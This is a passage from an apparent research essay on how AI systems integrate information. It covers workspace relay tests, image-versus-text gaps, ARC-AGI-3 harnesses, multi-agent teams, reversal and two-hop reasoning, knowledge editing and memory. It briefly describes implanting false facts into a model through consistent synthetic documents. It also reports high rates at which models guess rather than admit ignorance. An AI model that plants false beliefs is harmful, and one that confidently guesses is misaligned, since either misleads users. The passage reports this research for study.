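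This is compatible with the experiment in which 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the J-space in the right order. Those numbers are the results of successive steps, and a model could have access to each result without having access to the process that produced it. Similarly, a person who is asked for seven times eight may answer 56 at once and have no idea how the number came to mind. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space makes only results available, but they say the evidence is still insufficient. Researchers could test this by asking a model for both its intermediate results and its method, and checking each against what happened in its layers. If Dehaene and Naccache are right, the model should be much more accurate about the results.

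## Do separately built parts combine what they know?

A part that receives a message can combine it with what it already knows, or pass on an answer that another part worked out. The two can look the same from outside. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu describe a way to tell them apart and try it on small networks whose modules communicate through a workspace.

In the example, one module tracks who is holding each object and another tracks where each person is. Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. When asked where the football is, the network answers "room". The first module may have sent "Jeff" to the second, which then looked up his location in its own records. That would be recombination. But if the first module also had access to people's locations, it could have sent "room" for the second to repeat, which would be relay.

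The network is right in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show which method it used. Cutting the channel doesn't show this either, because the second module needs the message whether it contains a name or an answer. Researchers often also swap in a message from a different input. Suppose Bill has the football in that other input, and he is in the hospital in both inputs. A relayed message would contain "hospital", while a recombined one would contain "Bill", and the second module would look him up and also answer "hospital".

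The solution is to choose the other input more carefully. He and Wu use one in which Bill has the football but is in the kitchen. They insert the first module's message from that input while the network is working on the original question, and each way of treating the message now gives a different location as the answer.

| What the second module does with the new message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room, where Jeff is |
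| Relays the answer it contains | Kitchen, where Bill is in the other input |
| Combines "Bill" with its own records | Hospital, where Bill is in the original input |

The test was checked on networks built for the purpose, some of which could only relay information and others only recombine it. It was correct in all 4,096 cases.

### How training decides between relay and recombination

The main network is a language model with 6.9 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One module reads only the records of who holds what, and another reads only the records of where people are. Training rewarded only correct final answers, so the modules had to learn what to send. Four trained versions correctly answered 98 percent of new questions that required both kinds of record. After the swap, they gave the answer expected from recombination in 97 percent of 2,048 cases, compared with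 0.4 percent without the swap.

The message worked by changing what the second module looked up. When He and Wu left the new message in place but restored the module's original memory queries, the original answer came back in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases. Using the new queries with the old message had the same effect as swapping the message, also in 2,047 cases. In another version, one message went to three modules that stored people's locations, colours and access rights. All three combined it correctly with their own records in 84 percent of trials.

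The main network's design made this result more likely, because neither module could answer a two-step question alone. He and Wu therefore trained other versions in which one module could read both sets of records. These versions still recombined about 97 percent of the time.

Relay appeared when the second module's records were unreliable during training. In one model, the first module could read everything, and the researchers scrambled the second module's records on every two-step training question. The records were intact during testing, but this model still relayed in 511 of 512 cases. An otherwise identical model trained on intact records recombined in all 512. Both models were almost perfectly accurate, and both failed without the workspace. Scrambling the records on only a quarter of the two-step training questions still made relay the usual outcome.

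A third kind of network did not use its workspace. It had specialised modules, competition for a limited store and a broadcast to every module, so it would have done well on a checklist of workspace features. But one module could read all the records and chain the steps by itself, and replacing the broadcast with one from another input changed none of 2,048 answers.

Ablation can also make a workspace look less important than it is. When He and Wu added a second channel between the modules and switched off the workspace, two models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers. But swapping a message in the same workspace changed 76 and 134 answers to the ones expected from recombination.

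### From a toy network to a deployed one

He and Wu also tried the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained model from 2024. The model first named the owner of an object. The user then showed it a table of names and locker codes and asked for that person's code. When the researchers swapped the model's internal representation of the name for another person's, the model gave the new person's code from the table in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12. It gave the code from the other input in only 11, up from 5. When the swap changed the answer, it mostly led to recombination, but it left 56 answers unchanged. Later tokens could have picked up the original name by many routes in the transformer.

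These experiments show that two systems with the same parts and nearly the same scores can divide the work differently, but they can't show how any deployed system divides it. The small networks were trained on worlds with four objects, four people and four places, and every question had one definite answer. A deployed assistant combines vague and partly conflicting documents with knowledge learned from a vast amount of text.

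A deployed system would be easier to test in one way, since its parts mostly exchange text that a researcher can read and edit. But finding questions for which ignoring, relaying and recombining give different answers would be harder, because the language model may already know whatever the search tool returns. Invented facts would avoid this problem. He and Wu suggest using them to test a workspace placed between the retrieval components of a pretrained model, and they name the J-space in Claude as another natural target.

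The finding about unreliable records may matter most for deployed systems. When a language model is trained on questions about recent events, where its own knowledge is often out of date, the training similarly favours relaying what it retrieves. How models actually resolve conflicts between retrieved text and learned knowledge is a separate question.

### The same problem as text and as a picture

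Vision and language offer a simpler way to test the connection between separately trained parts. A researcher can take a problem that a model solves as text, turn the text into an image, and see whether the model still solves it. If the vision encoder and the language model work together fully, the model should do about as well with the image as with the text.

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, did this with 500 mathematics problems, which they printed in black on a white background. A model might do worse simply because it misreads the image, so they added a condition in which it first transcribed the image and then worked from its own transcription. The total loss then splits into two parts:

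text − image = (text − transcription) + (transcription − image)

The first bracket measures what the model loses by misreading the image, and the second measures what it loses by reasoning directly from an image it can read.

| Model | Correct from text | From its own transcription | From the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% |
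| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 11 points lower when it worked from the image than when it worked from the original text. Misreading caused none of this drop, since the model did slightly better from its own transcription than from the original text. The language model could evidently read the words in the image and solve the problems, but it often failed to do both at once.

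Lau and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-VL-8B had correctly transcribed 92 percent of the problems it answered wrongly from the image. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model transcribed 97 percent of all the problems correctly and got about a quarter of them wrong even when given them as text.

Newer models also score lower when the text of a question is shown as an image. Across Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the gap averaged only 2.5 points on the mathematics problems, which are easy for these models, but 7.5 points on graduate-level science questions. Those scores don't show how much of the loss came from misreading. Misreading can't easily explain the results in *VISTA-Bench* (2026), where Ovis2.5-9B lost 1 point on perception questions, 9.4 on reasoning and 15.7 on knowledge when the text became an image.

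*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced individual concepts in a problem with pictures. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one picture and by about 20 points with more. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than a point, so longer inputs alone do not explain the drop. Models trained to reason step by step lost less accuracy, but different prompting strategies did not reduce the loss.

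One explanation is that models reason less when a problem is presented as an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models wrote much shorter answers to these problems and often skipped the working. Training them on their own text-based reasoning, paired with the images, closed the gap. But Lau and colleagues tested whether answer length explained their results and found that it didn't, so skipped steps are probably not the full explanation.

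Another explanation, from earlier work that *Process then Retrieve* (2026) describes, is that a model may finish identifying what is in an image only after the early layers that recall facts have run. Suppose a user asks who designed the bridge in a photograph. The early layers can start recalling facts about the bridge at once if the question names it, but if the model has to recognise it first, the name may become available only in later layers, which can't pass it back to the early ones. Writing the name down would solve this problem, because the name would re-enter at the first layer as text. This would help explain why transcription works so well.

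More training can help the parts combine what they know. Lau and colleagues found problems that models solved as text but not as images, then used reinforcement learning to train the models on the image versions. The training images contained only printed text, yet the models also improved on geometric diagrams, charts and questions about physical space. The gap between text and image performance therefore seems to come from too little shared training, rather than from the parts having begun as separate networks.

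### One model, two scaffolds

Scaffolds also have to connect what a model works out at one step with what it can use at the next. The clearest evidence about this connection comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an agent has to explore each game, build a model of how it works, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline, and people can solve every game. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people.

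In November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model needed a special setup to reach that score. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this ARC Prize figure that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model using the standard harness carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The leaderboard describes the Provider Adapter as giving the model no rules, hints or extra tools.

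ARC Prize published more detailed results for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, extra effort made almost no difference, so the games themselves can't have been very hard for the model. It also used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter on games it solved with both harnesses. In the standard setup, it apparently spent much of its effort working out things it had already worked out.

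OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

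Someone who takes the gap as a sign of a weak core can point out that the standard harness allows notes. A person who expects to forget something can write down what matters, and a model that understood a game should be able to do the same. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize also defended the standard setup, arguing that comparisons are fair only if no company's model gets special settings.

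The reply is that the human players also kept their memories from one move to the next. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it removes something they were trained to rely on. The adapter can't be supplying the solutions, because it returns only what the model produced. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help and reached only 38.3 percent, though on a different set of games.

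The adapter therefore looks like a fair aid for judging how well a model reasons. The standard score measures how well a model can decide what its later self will need to know, which is a narrower but real skill. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this than its predecessor was, but it still loses about 30 points when it has to rely on its notes.

Other harnesses are harder to judge. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. The company has a product to promote, and a harness can do much more than preserve memory. To find out what the harness contributed, researchers would have to remove its functions one at a time and see which losses the model could make up for on its own.

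### Prompted and trained tool use

A developer can describe a tool in a model's prompt or train the model to use it. van Duijn and colleagues list several ways for an agent to learn, including plain prompts, worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, self-reflection and reinforcement learning. Of these, only reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. A model that knows a tool only from its prompt has to rely on habits it formed elsewhere, whereas repeated attempts during training shape when a model calls the tool, what it requests and how it uses the result.

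This training could encourage a model either to relay what a tool returns or to combine it with what the model already knows, depending on the tool. A calculator returns a finished answer, which the model is right to copy into its reply. Zooming in on a photograph returns only more detail, which the model still has to interpret, so NVIDIA's training with such tools rewarded the model for combining that detail with what it already knew.

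GPT-6 Astra gave a good example of combined work in a different ARC-AGI-3 setup, where it could write and run its own code. One game was a maze with guards and moving patrols. The model wrote programs for pathfinding, combat and the patrols' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened in the game. The last program is the clearest example of combined work, because the model used its output to test its own understanding. ARC Prize treats these results as the work of the model and its tools together, since the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

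None of this isolates the effect of training, because Astra had trained extensively before it saw these games. A cleaner experiment would take one base model and one set of tools, prompt one copy and train another, and then alter the tools' outputs as He and Wu altered messages. The trained copy might combine the results better but still perform worse with an unfamiliar scaffold, a problem Kimi K3 already has.

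### One agent or several at the same cost

A team of agents usually uses more computation than one agent, so it can do better even if its members don't work together particularly well. To find out whether collaboration itself helps, researchers have to give the team and the single agent the same amount of computation.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on questions that required several linked steps, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. With equal numbers of tokens for reasoning, the single agent consistently did as well as the teams or better. This fits Ferreira's finding that groups of small identical models gained nothing from debate that they couldn't get from voting with the same amount of compute. Both results come from models much weaker than the best ones available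 now.

It is hard to define equal computing resources for a single agent and a team. An earlier comparison by Kim and colleagues gave both the same average number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. But as *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out, the single agent took 7.2 turns and a centrally managed team took 27.7. The newer study sets a fixed limit for each task and counts everything the agents generate towards it, including hidden reasoning, tool calls and messages between agents, so coordination uses up part of a team's limit.

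*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* explains the disadvantage of teams with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let A be the correct answer, C everything the first agent has in its context, and M the message it sends. If the second agent sees only M, then

I(A; M) ≤ I(A; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can't reveal more about the answer than the context it came from. The two sides are equal only if the message preserves everything in the context that bears on the answer.

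Tomašev and colleagues imagine a team in which one agent extracts a company's revenue and income figures and another analyses the trends. Suppose the company sold a large subsidiary and disclosed the sale in a footnote to its filing. The first agent leaves the footnote out because its job is to extract figures. The second sees revenue fall by a third and reports that customers are leaving. Both agents do their jobs properly, but the first has to decide what is relevant without knowing what the second will need.

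The loss is avoidable if the second agent can open the filing itself or ask a question. Nothing is lost when a short message is complete, as when one agent asks another for the sum of a column. The theorem also concerns only how much information is available, not how well an agent can use it. OpenAI notes that a fuller context window can slightly impair a model's performance, so a good two-page summary may be more useful to an agent than the original two hundred pages.

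Teams should therefore do best when the work divides into pieces that depend little on one another, or when no single agent could hold all the material. Searching fifty companies' filings for mentions of a lawsuit is one example. Multi-step questions should suit teams poorly, because each step depends on the one before and agents can leave something out at every handover.

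## Does stored information reach everything the system does?

If a friend tells you that she has moved from Leeds to Lisbon, you will send her next birthday card to Portugal, stop inviting her to lunch on Saturdays, and guess that she is learning Portuguese, although she mentioned none of this. An AI system can hold the same fact in its weights, in its current input, in a document that a search tool can fetch, or in a notes file that remains after the conversation ends. Where the fact is held strongly affects how many of its consequences the system draws.

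### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on facts about invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the name and the description in the same order. When the description had come first in training, the largest GPT-3 model could supply the name from the description in 96.7 percent of tests, but could almost never supply the description from the name. When the name had come first, it could supply the description from the name in 50 percent of tests, but never the name from the description. It gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so it hadn't learned the reversed fact even weakly.

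Larger models, more facts and extra examples in both orders made no difference. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. Yet models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so they could evidently infer "B is A" from "A is B".

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this reading. In its controlled tests, the failure came from the order of words in training and nearly vanished when the training data included facts in both orders. But according to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), such training seems to store the two directions as separate entries, so a model could answer both questions without using a single stored fact for both.

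For well-documented facts, the gap between direct and reversed questions is now much smaller. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It first checked whether a model had stored a fact, by having the model complete it in its original passage, and then tested recall in both directions. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts when the question followed the original order and 74 percent when the order was reversed. Written reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, which suggests that the models had stored the association but couldn't always produce the answer from it.

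Wikipedia's facts also appear in many other documents, probably in both orders, so this test is easier than the one with invented celebrities. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on invented facts. After ordinary training, it failed at reversal even with 16 attempts. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to search its own knowledge in writing, and it sometimes succeeded.

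In one written trace, the model was asked to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It recalled Cassidy Hammond, who designed a floating city, then Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, and so on through the list, rejecting each in turn. It was using each fact in the direction it had learned, from name to description. This method fails if the right name never comes up or if the model misremembers the description. The same model did much better with all the facts in its prompt.

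### Joining two facts

Answering a two-hop question requires first answering another question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training also included the two-hop answers for 450 other couples as examples. GPT-4o and three smaller models learned the individual facts and usually answered two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

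The models could combine two facts without writing out the steps when both facts had appeared in one training document or were in the prompt. They could also combine a new fact with one they already knew. For example, a model that had just learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

One possible reason for the failures is the order of the layers, since a model may identify Hay only after the layer that holds Hay's birthplace has run. Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the upper ones, but the models still failed. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found another reason in a small model with eight layers. Its lower layers correctly identified the linking person or thing. But when the model had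 learned the second fact only in isolation, the lower layers had always looked up the answer, and the upper layers had learned only to turn it into a word. When Zhang and colleagues passed information through the same layers twice, the second pass could do the lookup, and the model improved substantially.

Some models fail to use information even when all of it is in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models received three people's birth years and three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The models then had to answer a question about one of those other people. Guessing would score 33.3 percent. Transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50 percent, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

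The strongest models are far better at this. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of two-hop questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 46 percent. Gemini's score rose to 60 percent when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. The numbers contain no useful information but give the model more positions at which to compute. When the prompt contained tables of the relevant facts and repeated them, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly.

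GPT-6 Astra went further later in the year. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, which both models answer without reasoning tokens. Four of the prompts ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each prompt describes the city less directly than the last.

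| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The post estimates Astra's limit at four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. It suggests, only as a hypothesis, that Astra benefits from looping, the remedy Zhang and colleagues used. In a separate test of chained lookups, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports 100 percent accuracy for Astra, including at ten hops, and 63 percent for GPT-5.5.

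These results rule out any general inability to combine facts silently. They don't show whether Astra could connect Russ to Showing, because all the facts about elements and airports were in its original training data, often in many documents. Earlier models had the most trouble combining two facts learned separately and recently, and this case matters most for a system that is supposed to learn as it works.

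### Changing one fact and its consequences

Developers sometimes want to correct a fact without retraining the whole model. ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, does this by adding the product of two vectors to one of the model's weight matrices:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

Here u and v are chosen so that the new matrix gives the new answer for one subject and changes as little else as possible. But most facts affect other facts. If a footballer changes teams, the answers to questions about his coach and home stadium should change too, while his nationality should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls the related changes that should happen positive ripple effects, and accidental damage to facts like his nationality negative ones.

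Editing methods have been much better at changing a fact than at updating what follows from it. A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that methods such as ROME averaged below 50 percent in the original study of ripple effects, although larger models did better. Even those scores may be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 31.9 percent of the benchmark's questions about consequences, the answer appeared word for word in the edited fact, so a model could answer correctly by copying.

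*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces some failures to the order of the layers. An edit in a late layer can come after the point where the model would have used it. Models also gave the edited answer to some questions that called for a different one. Making the edit redundantly nearly doubled accuracy on two-hop questions, a gain of at least 15.5 points, but made the edits less precise and the model's language less natural.

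Written reasoning doesn't fix the problems with these methods, though it helps a lot with two-hop questions. *CRANE* (2026) found that the methods fail in new ways on models that reason before answering, and that the usual tests miss these failures because they don't cover the reasoning.

A method closer to how people learn is to train a model on many documents that take the new fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used this method to implant false facts and found that they took hold best when the documents were consistent and stated the fact directly. The documents' realism and the standing of the people and institutions making the claim mattered much less. A person would normally give more weight to a medical journal than to a stranger. People update imperfectly too, and often keep relying on a news report after accepting that it was wrong. But someone who hears that a footballer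 has changed clubs doesn't usually need to be told that he has a new coach.

### When a document contradicts the weights

Retrieval doesn't require changing the weights, because it puts the retrieved document in the current input, where models use facts most flexibly. But the weights may still hold a different answer from the one in the document.

In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou tested what models do when a document contradicts what they have learned. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, along with documents in which they had changed the answer by a little or a lot. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60 percent of the time. They were less likely to accept a document's answer if it was far from the truth, and more likely to accept it if they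 had assigned a low probability to their own.

Similarly, a sensible reader who thinks a tablet contains 20 milligrams will probably believe a leaflet that lists 25, but will suspect a misprint if it lists 2,000. So the models were combining the document with what they had learned, at least to some extent, although they deferred to the document too readily. Newer models may weigh the two differently. Training could make them rely on documents more or less, as it did with the small networks that learned to relay messages when their own records were unreliable.

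A document also has no effect unless the system retrieves it. *CRANE* describes editing methods that don't change the model's weights and instead store corrections in an external memory, indexed by the question. They work for the original question but fail when someone rewords it or asks about a consequence of the corrected fact. An assistant with a note about your friend's move to another time zone would have the same problem if "Where does she live?" retrieved the note but "What time should I ring her?" didn't.

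### Knowing when to look something up

A system with a search tool has to judge whether it needs to search. This requires self-monitoring, because the model has to estimate how reliable its own answer would be before anyone checks it.

Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the Wikipedia facts tested, but without reasoning could not reliably recall between a quarter and a third of them. Obscure facts were the main problem. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most popular. It could directly recall only 63.3 percent of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6 percent of the popular ones.

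Models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but no more than 20 percent of the facts they hadn't stored. Ideally, a model would answer at once when it can, think longer when the fact is stored but hard to reach, and search when it isn't stored. People often make this distinction without effort. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue will keep trying, but won't spend a minute trying to remember a stranger's phone number.

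Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they can't answer a question. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed at, among those it failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). It had earlier reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026).

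A model can have a high rate and still give few wrong answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses at 6 of the other 10 has a rate of 60 percent. One that answers 50 correctly and guesses at 10 of the other 50 has a rate of 20 percent but makes more errors. A low rate could also come from general caution. Still, a model that guesses at more than half of what it doesn't know will probably miss many occasions to search, however good its search tool is. A better test of self-monitoring would offer the tool with a small penalty for each use and check whether the model used it mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

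### Notes that outlast a conversation

Fan and Lan point out that an agent's "memory" may be a log of events, a searchable store, the text currently in its context or a library of skills it can run. To store a fact such as your friend's move, the model or the scaffold usually writes a note to a file, and the scaffold later loads all or part of that file into a prompt.

Models can reverse and combine facts in the prompt much better than facts newly learned in training, so they can use a note well once it is in the prompt. The system loses information earlier, when it writes and selects the notes. The note "lives in Lisbon" leaves out when she moved, and the agent may need that date to explain why a parcel went astray. The file may also contain a note with her old Leeds address, and unless the notes have dates, the model can't tell which is right. Like Otto with his notebook, the agent depends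 on how carefully it wrote things down.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points lower on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could carry forward only its own notes, which gives one measure of these losses. But those games are much shorter than a working relationship. To test memory over months, researchers could tell an agent a fact in week 1, update the fact in week 5, and in week 20 assign a task that depends on it without mentioning it. They should score both whether the agent's plan reflects the change and whether the agent can state the new fact when asked.

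### Learning after release

An agent could avoid selecting notes if each day's experience changed its weights. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it is trained on new material. This happens because a network stores different facts and skills in overlapping sets of weights, so new training can change weights that earlier learning depends on. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involved adding one, then on sums that involved adding two, and it rapidly lost the first set.

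Mixing old material with the new reduces the damage. While Chaudhry and colleagues taught Gemini 2.5 Flash their invented facts, they also kept training it on its original instruction and reasoning data. When Balesni and colleagues instead trained different kinds of fact in separate stages, their model became worse at recalling single facts, even though they ran through all the stages twice. Mixing in old data is practical for a company that still has it, but repeating the process for every user every night would be expensive.

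A model that learns new facts without forgetting old ones must also be able to use the new facts in the rest of what it does. *PropMEND* trains a second network to change the model's weights so that the model learns a fact's consequences along with the fact. Chaudhry and colleagues instead trained a model to make better use of whatever it learns, then tested it on a second set of invented facts that had played no part in its reasoning training. The model could still combine these facts in writing about as well as the first set, whereas a rival method, which added worked-out consequences to the training data, gave no benefit on the new set. This is encouraging for continual learning because a model might need to learn how to search its own knowledge only once.

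### What amnesia leaves intact

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation, understand jokes and score above average on intelligence tests, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events and forgot people he had just met. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over several days, although each time he believed he had never tried it before.

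A language model without a notes file resembles Molaison in some ways. It has extensive knowledge from before a certain date and can reason about whatever is in its context window, but it retains nothing after the conversation ends. The context window can hold the text of several books, whereas Molaison lost track of new information once something distracted him. However, his tracing improved with practice, while a deployed model's weights usually stay the same however often it repeats a task.

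Molaison's case suggests that a mind can be integrated from moment to moment without forming new lasting memories. What he saw could still affect what he said, decided and did. On this evidence, an AI system doesn't need lasting memory to have shared access to information or common control within a conversation. It does need some form of lasting memory for shared learning to continue after the conversation ends. That may be why Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score long-term memory as a separate ability in their definition of general intelligence.

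The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues lists identity as a separate reason for giving agents memory, alongside coherent conversation, adaptation and continual learning. Molaison kept much of his identity because he remembered his childhood and knew his own name and family, but he could no longer add to that history. An agent's training gives it no comparable past as an individual, so its notes may be the only link between the agent that made a promise on Monday and the one that has to keep it on Friday.

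## Do AI abilities rise and fall together?

A language model that does well at mathematics usually does well at coding, factual questions and reading too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects test results, found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. The abilities are integrated in the sense that they vary together. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago and still disagree about what causes it.

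### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose five models take three tests and get these percentages right:

| Model | Reading | Arithmetic | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 50 |

The correlation between two tests, r, compares each model's distance from the average on one test (x) with its distance from the average on the other (y):

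r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. For reading and arithmetic, r is 700 divided by 1,000, or 0.7. The other two pairs also correlate at 0.7, even though models A, B and C rank in a different order on each test. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, a *positive manifold*.

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. Here all three tests get the same weight, so this first component is just a model's average score. If K tests all correlate at r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

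(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

In the example, that is 80 percent. Factor analysis is a similar method meant to exclude whatever is specific to each test, and its dominant dimension is the general factor.

The formula gives a higher share when there are fewer tests. When r is 0.5, the first component accounts for 62.5 percent of the variation in four tests but only 54 percent in twelve. Even if four tests were unrelated, it would account for 25 percent. The share also doesn't depend on how hard each test is. These models are much worse at coding than at reading, but adding 30 points to every coding score would leave the share unchanged.

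### Three explanations of the human factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904 and proposed that one shared capacity, a kind of mental energy, contributes to performance on every test. Later versions of the theory identify this capacity with processing speed or with a network that links the parietal and frontal parts of the brain. Krakauer (2026) reviews the evidence in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Independently built sets of tests yield general factors that correlate above 0.95, and a person's score on the factor predicts job performance, education and health.

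Godfrey Thomson proposed that tests correlate because they use some of the same processes, and Ramus applied this explanation to animals. If each test used a random 70 percent of thousands of small, independent processes, any two tests would correlate at about 0.7, as in the table.

In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities reinforce one another as they develop. A child with a large vocabulary gets more out of science lessons, and those lessons teach the child more words. Over years, abilities that began unrelated would become correlated.

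All three accounts can produce the same correlations. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single cause behind it. In Thomson's theory and the theory of mutual reinforcement, the pattern is real but has no single cause.

Each account has a counterpart in language models. A trained network might have one general mechanism for reasoning, or thousands of learned skills that different tests use in different combinations. Learning one skill might also have helped it learn others, though in a model with fixed weights this could only have happened during training.

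### How strong the factor is in AI models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) was an early large study. Its 2024 journal version covers 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Scores on its 12 tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation. In people, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation.

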